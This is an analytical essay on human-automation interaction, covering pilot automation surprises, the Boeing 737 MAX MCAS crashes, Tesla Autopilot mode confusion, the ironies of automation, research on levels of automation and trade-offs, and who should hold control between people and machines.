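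Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that automation surprises come from complacency and attentional bias. As de Boer and Dekker describe this model, people come to trust automation too much when it keeps working. They check it less carefully, or look at the display without taking it in, and lose track of the situation. They may become more careless the longer nothing goes wrong, but one clear failure can considerably reduce their trust.

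In the sensemaking model that Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed in 2016, pilots interpret what they see based on what they already think is happening, so even attentive pilots can overlook signs that don't fit. When the mismatch becomes too large to overlook, they are surprised and have to work out again what is happening.

Both models could explain the aircraft that turned back during its approach. A complacent pilot might not have checked the new route because the computer usually gets routes right. A second pilot might have checked it but assumed it started from the aircraft's present position. Reminders to monitor the automation would help the complacent pilot, while the second pilot would need a clearer display or practice with ambiguous information.

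De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each model and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall after the surprise? | It may fall considerably | It need not fall | 59% reported no change, and 9% chose 4 or higher on a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust) |
| Who noticed the surprise? | An alerting system or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot |
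| What caused it? | Too much trust and loss of situational awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% lack of knowledge |

They concluded that the answers fitted the sensemaking model on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests.

The result on trust is the most straightforward, though 41% of pilots reported some loss of trust, and the complacency model predicts only that one failure may reduce trust considerably. The statistical test does not help much, because it showed that the answers were not spread evenly across the six options, and neither model had predicted an even spread. The typical respondent also had 7,500 hours of flying experience, and a single odd event may not change an opinion formed over that much flying.

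The 89% figure depends largely on the question asked. Pilots who recall exclaiming "What is it doing now?" are recalling surprises they noticed, so the survey would miss any problem that complacency kept a pilot from ever noticing. The gap between 89% and 5% is also odd for a cockpit with two pilots. Whenever one pilot points out a surprise to the other, one has noticed it and the other has heard about it from a colleague. If both remembered such events equally well, the survey should have found similar numbers of each. Perhaps both pilots usually notice at about the same time, or people forget the surprises that somebody else spotted. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots might credit themselves to protect their self-esteem, but consider this slightly far-fetched.

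The percentages for causes use inconsistent denominators. Pilots could name several causes per event, and they named 315 for 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots named too much trust or complacency in 38 cases, which is 12% of the causes but 21% of the events. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the events, since 63% of 315 is 198, which is more than the number of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of the events, pilots blamed complacency slightly *more* often than lack of knowledge.

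The case for the sensemaking model therefore depends heavily on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker take it mostly as a sign that pilots did not understand the system. They argue that certified aircraft systems seldom break or contain design errors, so most likely the automation was working as intended and the pilot expected something else. But surprises are also uncommon, at around one in 110 flights, so even rare faults could account for a fair share of them. The survey did not include checks of any of the events against maintenance records or flight data.

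The written questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues is better evidence that knowledge matters, because inattention can't explain wrong answers from pilots who had nothing to monitor. The questionnaire doesn't rule out complacency in flight, and the same pilot could easily be complacent and also lack knowledge.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in less than five months. In each crash, one faulty sensor caused fixed-capability automation to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

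The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing countered this pitch-up tendency partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked.

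MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from just one was enough to start the cycle.

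The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, the first aircraft to crash, had not heard of MCAS. Neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned it, according to the Indonesian investigators' statement in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia report finds*. Pilots had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", in which the stabiliser keeps moving when it should not. The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottles, cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor with two switches, and trim the aircraft by hand.

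Some of what pilots knew about the older automation could have misled them. If the autopilot wrongly drove the nose down, pulling back on the column triggered a switch under the floor that stopped the stabiliser motor. This switch did not work against MCAS, because Boeing intended MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the aircraft would therefore have seemed unpredictable to its pilots, even though its designers could predict it completely. Whether pulling back worked depended on which program was moving the stabiliser, and the pilots might have no idea which one it was.

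The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew realised what the stabiliser was doing, and the captain cut the power to its motor. When he restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

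On 29 October 2018 the next crew took off from Jakarta. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up and extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from activating for almost two minutes. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. After the crew retracted them again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

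The captain countered these activations with the trim switches but apparently never told the first officer he was doing so. After the captain handed over the controls, the first officer did not trim enough to counter further activations. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Pilots had more information by the time of the second crash. In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and include an instruction to leave the stabiliser's electric power off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS activated twice. The pilots discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them.

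By then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief uses of the electric trim, which suggests that somebody had restored the power. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

A mistaken expectation explains the Lion Air crash better than complacency does, since the pilots did not know MCAS existed and so could not have trusted it too much. But the crash also involved a broken sensor and a design that relied on it, so a pilot who survived such a flight could correctly have ticked "system malfunction" in the Dutch survey.

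### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

To assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately trim away the extra force on the column and use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing also expected pilots to react within three seconds, following the aviation administration's guidance. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

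The tests did not simulate the false sensor reading that set off MCAS in the accidents, so they left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings that the same reading triggered. Pilots in the simulator had to recognise one problem, while the accident crews faced several that seemed to call for different checklists. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, differed from Boeing's assumptions.

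Diarra and colleagues report that being startled disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Startle may not explain the slow reactions to MCAS, because the stick shaker had been running since take-off and the first shock may have passed. Constant noise and competing warnings probably mattered more. The stabiliser's movements may have made things worse, because it stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later, which does not look much like a stabiliser running continuously.

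The NTSB drew a comparison with Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the series of failure messages on the display did not help the crew diagnose the fault quickly or connect it with the right procedure. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce before assuming pilots would respond correctly. It also recommended diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

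### What investigators attributed to the design and to the crews

Indonesia's investigators listed nine main factors in the Lion Air crash. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019) reports that the causes they described included maintenance lapses and poor coordination between the pilots, as well as the design and its oversight. The investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The day before the crash, mechanics had replaced the left sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high, and their installation test did not reveal the error.

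US congressional staff focused more on the manufacturer and its regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes their conclusion that the crashes resulted from Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it reflects the views of one political party more than an accident investigation would.

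Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the Ethiopian authorities' final report, which gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and MCAS's dependence on a single sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation.

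The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived the fault, so what the pilots did mattered. But even that crew took several activations to recognise the problem, and the captain briefly turned the power back on. A design has too little margin for error if it is safe only when an ordinary crew does better than this under a continuous stall warning. Whether the crews deserve any blame is a separate question, which the NTSB's 2019 report did not address.

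### Drivers who thought Autopilot was on

Drivers can also lose track of what their automation is doing. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla Model X* (2023), Momen, de Visser and colleagues had groups of two or three people ride around the US Air Force Academy in a 2017 Tesla. Its Autopilot could steer within a lane, control speed and change lanes. Drivers watched a five-minute training video, practised with the controls and answered questions about them. They then drove three loops of 12.8 miles, using the automation as much as possible, while cameras recorded the conversation. The researchers analysed recordings from 18 groups.

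In one group, the experimenter asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver replied, "Oh, it's not on? I thought it was on." The front passenger had thought so too, and asked whether Autopilot had just taken them through a stretch of bends. The driver decided they had probably turned it off earlier. If a driver makes this mistake and relaxes at the wheel, there may be nobody steering the car.

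The controls make the mistake easy to understand. Drivers could turn Autopilot off with a stalk, by braking or by applying force to the steering wheel. But while Autopilot was steering, the car beeped at drivers who did not apply enough force to show that their hands were on the wheel. A driver who pushed the wheel to stop the beeping could therefore switch off the automatic steering by accident. Momen and colleagues do not establish whether this happened to the confused driver, but this kind of mistake resembles the mode errors that pilots make. They cite earlier studies that also found mode confusion among Tesla drivers. In one of these, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley blamed the lack of noticeable audio warnings.

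Another driver was using Autopilot when a deer crossed the road. The driver waited for the car to stop by itself, but it did not, and the driver took over at the last minute. The driver knew that Autopilot was on but was wrong about what it would do.

Eight of the 18 groups (44%) talked about problems with the automation, but this category included boredom and fears of losing driving skills, so the figure is not a rate of mode confusion. Most participants were probably new to the car, and the researchers had told them to use Autopilot as much as they could. Regular owners might make fewer such mistakes because they know the controls better, or more because they pay less attention. The study also relied on what people said aloud, so it would have missed a driver who never realised that Autopilot was off, unless someone else in the car noticed.

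## How much control should people keep?

A common answer is that machines should do the routine work and people should take over when the machine cannot cope. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement tends to defeat itself. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. Because the machine does the easy work, operators come to the hard cases with less practice than they used to have.

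Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one output level to another with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when an alarm sounds. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings.

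An operator who has to step in at once also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but she has no time for that.

Monitoring is also hard. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

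Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training, because operators get almost no practice on the job. Simulators help, but trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses.

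Bainbridge thought machines should control some things. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. A person may have time to work out what is wrong if a failure develops over several minutes. For failures that take only a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

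Her paper argues from scattered studies, some of which supported different conclusions. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

### Testing the trade-off

Later researchers turned the ironies into a testable prediction. As the degree of automation rises, performance should improve while the automation works, but return-to-manual performance (how well a person does the task after the automation stops doing it) should get worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

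Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The tasks ranged from process control to aviation, and the measures differed as well, so the researchers could not simply average the scores. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether performance rose or fell along the ranking. Their measure was Kendall's tau. Leaving out ties, it is

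τ = (pairs where more automation went with better performance − pairs where it went with worse) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance was worse with more automation in all three pairs, τ is (0 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1. If it was worse in two pairs and better in one, τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33.

The average tau was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for return-to-manual performance. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, also tended to fall (−0.29), as did workload, though less clearly. The results supported both halves of the prediction, but performance improved more consistently in routine work than it declined after a failure. Tau does not measure the size of an effect, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute count equally if both are statistically significant.

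Onnasch and colleagues also reported that the costs seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. For example, a system that warns an air traffic controller about two converging aircraft is analysing information, while a system that tells her which aircraft should climb is selecting an action. Someone who has to choose an action must first work out what is going on, but someone who receives a recommendation can skip that step. If this pattern is real, a useful rule of thumb is that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information quite heavily, but should leave the choice of action to anyone who may have to take over.

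An experiment on weapon release fits this advice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, the computer found and identified the target under partial automation, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers recommended that pilots keep the final decision, based on how well people performed rather than on moral grounds.

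### Twelve seconds in a simulated airspace

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off more recently and with a much larger group, 204 students who worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. They watched a map that usually showed about eight aircraft. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on, and keep any two from passing within both five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

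Half the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some highlighted pairs would miss each other safely, so the student had to judge which were real conflicts and move one aircraft to resolve each. For the other half, the automation found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both groups saw 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and the automation failed on the same six for both groups.

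Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. At 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, or about a third of the minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

The experiment does not precisely locate the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues reported. One group's automation only organised information and the other's carried out the action, so the two conditions were far apart on opposite sides of the boundary. A third group that received recommendations would have helped show where the drawbacks begin. The automation also failed on one conflict in five, far more often than anyone would accept in a real control room. Such frequent failures probably kept the students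 alert, and a controller whose system fails once in several years might respond more slowly.

Griffiths and colleagues asked the students about their workload, tiredness and trust every three minutes. For each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The students did worse when they felt busier, whereas researchers often blame poor takeovers on boredom. Handing tasks back to operators may keep them informed but leave them too busy to deal with a failure.

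Several of the more detailed results look unstable. In an earlier run of the higher-automation condition with 102 students, the researchers found that people stepped in more slowly as their trust in the automation rose. The new experiment did not reproduce that result. When the researchers combined both groups, people resolved more of the missed conflicts as their trust rose.

### Do the findings apply to professionals?

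David Kaber, who ran some of the early experiments on levels of automation, came to doubt how well the levels predict performance. He acknowledged that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that models built on human information processing may not accurately describe what operators do in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels because designers find them useful. He argued that researchers should make the levels more detailed before abandoning them, since researchers had nothing better.

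Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a handy model is not much use if it predicts badly. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested people other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They compared the results of these four with those of their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

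| Participants | Routine performance with more automation | Situation awareness with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | Worse (τ = −0.82) | No clear change |
| Military personnel doing a futuristic task | No clear change | No clear change |
| Air traffic controllers | No clear change | No clear change |
| Airline pilots | Better (τ = 1) | Not reported |
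| Nuclear plant operators | No clear change | Better (τ = 1) |

The nuclear operators' awareness improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decline. Jamieson and Skraaning remarked that the meta-analysis would presumably predict better if it excluded the professionals, at least for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

This is a fair reason not to apply the averages to a cockpit, but it does not refute the trade-off. Only one of the five studies, the one with air traffic controllers, provided a result for the return to manual control, and it showed no clear change. Whether the trade-off holds when a professional has to take over therefore remains an open question.

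Jamieson and Skraaning also collected reports from people who had tried to use levels of automation at work. Several airlines began with policies that ranked the levels in a strict order. They dropped the ranking after finding that pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system in ways that had no single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling for oil and gas, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

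Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model, arguing that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of it and elaborating others. That may be right, but a more elaborate model needs more data to test it, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the field could ever collect enough from realistic settings.

For now, designers can reasonably check a new design for the trade-off, but the trade-off is too uncertain to be the basis for deciding how much control a particular crew should have.

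### Limits on what machines may do

Some arguments for keeping people in control concern human welfare rather than takeover times. Hancock (2014), in *Automation: how much is too much?*, complained that engineers ask whether they can automate a task but seldom whether they should. He argued that automating every technical function would eventually damage the quality of human life, and suggested that some tasks and pastimes should be exempt. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems*, he went further, asking designers to give autonomous systems built-in limits that favour people and to put users' interests above technical and financial ones. He was not optimistic that society would listen.

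Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to workers because it gave them confidence that they could take over and because their status depended on it. Even a machine that performed perfectly would not remove these reasons to object. Hancock's answer to how much automation is too much was "it depends". That leaves designers to decide case by case, and the companies that employ them often have a financial reason to automate more.

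Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who studied cockpit automation, argued that pilots must be in command of a flight because they are responsible for its safety. To command, they have to be involved, and to be involved, they have to know what the automation is doing. They also have to be able to monitor it, so it must behave predictably. The Lion Air pilots could not meet these conditions because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Billings's argument is appealing because, under it, people do not have to answer for decisions they had no real power over.

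His requirement that automation be predictable is much harder to meet with adaptive autonomy. A system that makes its own plans is useful largely because its designers did not have to work out every plan in advance. The pilot could still command such a system by setting its goals, limiting what it may do and approving its plans before it acts. But if she approves a route because she finds nothing wrong with it in the 20 seconds available, she has little real control. Bainbridge's objection about monitoring also applies, because the better the system is at planning, the harder it is for the person to know when to overrule it.

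### High control and high automation together

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption that people must lose control as machines gain it, and blames Sheridan and Verplank's ladder for popularising it. He replaces the ladder with two separate scales, one for human control and one for automation, so a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Surgical robots can give a surgeon finer control than her hands would, letting her make more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach.

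Shneiderman does not recommend this combination for everything. People should keep most of the control when riding a bicycle or playing the piano because they enjoy getting good at it. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have to act without waiting for a person. Because nobody can step in when these devices go wrong, he says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once they are in wide use.

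Too much human control can also be dangerous. On some jet engines, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Pilots lose very little by being unable to use reverse thrust in flight. Similarly, some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

Separating the scales is an improvement, especially for tools that do one part of a job while the person does another. It works less well when the person and the machine do opposite things with the same control. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose up while MCAS trimmed it down, and the aircraft was so hard to fly because both had considerable power over the stabiliser. The designer of such a system has to decide which command takes priority, and scoring the system on two scales does not settle that. Shneiderman counts MCAS as excessive automation, which seems right,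 but his framework includes no measurement that Boeing could have used to find this out beforehand.

### The case for letting the machine act alone

Speed is the easiest argument for leaving people out of a decision. An airbag has to inflate before the driver knows there has been a crash. The ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft acts when the pilot has failed to, possibly after losing consciousness, so requiring approval would defeat its purpose.

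A second argument is based on how people behave when they have less to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' situation awareness got worse under automation when they turned to other tasks. It distinguished adaptive cruise control, which still requires drivers to watch the road, from highly automated driving, which allows them to look away. If drivers will predictably look away, a design that depends on them to catch its mistakes is unsafe. The designer could give them more of the driving to do or build a car that can manage without them. Keeping a nominal supervisor to reassure the public would not make the car much safer.

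The third argument is that researchers have paid too much attention to automation's failures. Joost de Winter, who had earlier defended the Fitts list with Dodou, asked in a 2019 commentary on Hancock whether the usual story about the pitfalls of automation was faulty. Investigators certainly see a biased sample of events. A crash involving automation can lead to a report of hundreds of pages, but nobody writes a report about a collision that was avoided because an autopilot held a tired crew at the right altitude. The Dutch pilot survey also suggests that the pitfalls may be overstated, since nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state.

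This argument counters the view that automation should be removed because it sometimes fails, but it does not show that removing people would be safer. People also prevent accidents, and those prevented accidents leave no record. A low accident rate for crews and automation together does not show how much each contributed.

### Crews that prevented something worse

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that designers are wrong to treat the variability of human performance as a fault to remove. They see it as a strength, because work seldom goes exactly as a designer imagined and people fill the gaps. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The standard display did not suit the work, so before each operation technicians worked out which sensor fed which channel, relabelled the channels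 and rebuilt the screen they needed. Staff came to call the rebuilt screen the "normal" one. Anyone who looked only at the results would have concluded that the equipment worked well as designed.

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, looked for the same ability in emergencies. Their FAA-sponsored report examines 14 airline accidents between 1988 and 2018 that ended better than anyone might have expected. They distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as flying by hand in good weather. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine failure. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out a new solution because no procedure fits, and it is where a person seems most valuable compared with fixed-capability automation.

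United Airlines flight 232 is their clearest case of it. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The aircraft began rolling to the right. The captain cut the power of the left wing engine, which levelled the wings, and the crew then learned to steer by running the two remaining engines at different power settings.

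To stop the aircraft from pitching slowly up and down, they also had to add power as the nose dropped and reduce it as the nose rose. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, so they flew towards Sioux City, Iowa, in a series of right turns. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft crashed on the runway. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. Without the crew's improvisation, almost certainly nobody would have survived.

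Qantas flight 72 is a closer example of an automation surprise. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false angle-of-attack readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Two minutes after the false readings began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, throwing people around the cabin. The pilots regained their altitude within 20 seconds, but less than three minutes later the nose went down again and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. Twelve people were seriously injured.

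The captain had chosen to fly by hand instead of engaging the second autopilot, and Sarter and colleagues say this let him respond faster when the nose dropped again. He also worked out that his display was unreliable and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. He descended cautiously in wide turns in case the aircraft pitched down again, then landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

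Even so, flying by hand did not give the captain full control. On the A330, the flight control computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces, and a defect in their software caused them to command a dive in response to a few false readings from one unit. The captain could correct the computers' mistake afterwards but could not prevent it. The software had authority over both the pilot and the autopilot, so choosing which of them should fly does not address its role.

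### What 14 good outcomes can prove

Sarter and colleagues chose the accidents because the crews had done well. This is a sensible way to find out what skilled crews do, but it cannot show how often crews rescue an aircraft. Suppose crews had faced 20 emergencies this severe and rescued the aircraft in 14, a success rate of 70%. If they had faced 1,400 and rescued the same 14, the rate would be 1%, but the report would contain the same cases. The report also compares five accidents in which both engines failed, but five cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

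The researchers acknowledged that they also left crews' mistakes out of the analysis. This omission matters in several cases. On American Airlines flight 1400, which had an engine fire over St Louis, the NTSB found that the crew prolonged the fire by interrupting an emergency checklist for less important tasks. On Air Transat flight 236, the crew responded to a fuel imbalance by moving fuel from the left wing to the right, where it leaked out through a broken pipe. They then skillfully glided the plane for 19 minutes without engines and landed safely in the Azores. A simple program that compared the fuel on board with the fuel the engines had burned might have spotted the leak earlier.

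The report also lists ways in which luck helped. United 232 had an instructor pilot among its passengers. He had read about a Japanese airliner that lost its hydraulics in 1985, wondered whether anyone could fly such an aircraft with the throttles alone, and practised it in a simulator. The weather was clear, the land around Sioux City was flat, and the emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. Extra pilots helped in four of the 14 accidents. Qantas flight 32, in which an engine failure set off more than 50 fault procedures, had five pilots on the flight deck.

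The instructor had practised his technique, but it was new to the rest of the crew. Once people understand a technique like this, engineers can program it. A fixed-capability machine could then fly the next aircraft that lost its hydraulics, perhaps more smoothly than a person could. It would still be no help with a failure that nobody had anticipated. A replanning system might help, provided that its model of the aircraft was still accurate after damage such as an engine tearing through the tail.

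Sarter and colleagues doubt that machines can manage this. They argue that AI systems stop learning once engineers have trained them, confuse correlation with cause and fail in situations slightly different from their training. These are reasonable worries about a system that has to land an aircraft. But the report relies heavily on writing from 2021 and earlier to support them, so it is a weak guide to what later systems can do. It also compares human successes with the general limitations of AI. A fairer test would put crews and machines through the same simulated emergencies, including some new to both, and count the failures of each.

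### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft makers have asked European regulators about letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone during cruise. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes experiments on this arrangement, done for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger became gradually more ill, and the lone pilot had to decide when to call the resting pilot back. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The experiments were too small to estimate the probability of any hazard, and the resting pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping.

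One drawback of letting the second pilot sleep is that he adds protection against slow emergencies but very little against fast ones. Under the researchers' procedure, he could not take any action or join in decisions for 15 minutes after returning to the cockpit, because a pilot who has just woken up is groggy. On Qantas 72, both dives were over within about five minutes of the first false reading, so a sleeping colleague could not have helped with either. On United 232, he would probably have recovered in time to help with the landing, but the captain needed to cut the left engine's power at once.

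### Counting crashes without a driver

Driverless taxis cover enough miles for researchers to calculate a crash rate, which they cannot do from the 14 accidents. Waymo runs these taxis in several American cities, and in 2025 its own researchers reported that its cars had considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They calculated the human rate mainly from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive, and adjusted it for unreported crashes.

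The company stood to gain from a good result, but the method counts failures as well as successes. The benchmark is average human drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of whom drive older cars without automatic emergency braking. Beating that average is a good reason to let a driverless taxi replace an ordinary driver, but it does not show that the taxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car, or that a trained person on board could not make it safer.

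Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. By a standard statistical rule, if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, its death rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n* per mile, with 95% confidence. The fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million miles. A single death would raise that requirement. If the software changed during those miles, the earlier ones might no longer count.

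The results do not transfer easily to aircraft either. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear, and they can usually slow down and stop while they wait, although stopping in a tunnel or in front of a fire engine can cause problems. The crew of United 232 could not stop their plane in midair to wait for advice.

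## Who should decide when control passes between person and machine?

Any system in which a person and a machine can both do the same job needs a rule for which of them does it and when. A driverless taxi that can ask remote staff for advice, for example, needs a rule for when to ask. The simplest rule is for the designer to allocate each task permanently, which works for an airbag but not for an airliner. Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that if designers had to allocate steering and height control permanently, they could build only four kinds of aircraft. The pilots would always do both jobs, the automation would always do both, or each would always do one, with two ways to divide them. None of these aircraft would be practical.

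Designers usually let control pass between the operator and the system. In adaptable automation the operator transfers control, and in adaptive automation the system does. Adaptive automation dates from 1974, when researchers at the University of Illinois were working on artificial intelligence for US Air Force cockpits. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted. William Rouse, one of the researchers, asked why a task should belong to only the pilot or only the computer if either could do it acceptably.

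### What makes the system switch

A system that transfers control automatically needs a trigger. The easiest trigger to implement is a critical event, such as an engine fire or an incoming missile. Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships, has a mode in which the operator controls everything and another in which the computer prepares the weapon but a person presses the fire button. It also has a fully automatic mode, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. Designers who use this kind of trigger assume the event will overload the operator, but the same event may overload one person and hardly affect another.

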